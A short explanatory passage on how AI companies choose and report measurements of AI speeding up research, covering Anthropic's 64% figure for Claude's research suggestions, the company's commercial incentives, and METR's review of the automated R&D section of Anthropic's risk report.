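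Companies also choose what to measure and how. Anthropic reports that Claude proposed a better next step than its researchers in 64% of 129 difficult moments, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone off course, and another copy of Claude judged the proposals. The comparison between models is useful, but Anthropic acknowledges that the 64% does not mean Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

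Commercial interests can lead a company to overstate or understate how much AI speeds up its research. Anthropic sells coding tools and has been preparing to list its shares, so it benefits if people believe that Claude makes programmers much faster. But a company that has promised extra precautions once AI speeds up research enough also has a reason to conclude that this has not happened yet. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.
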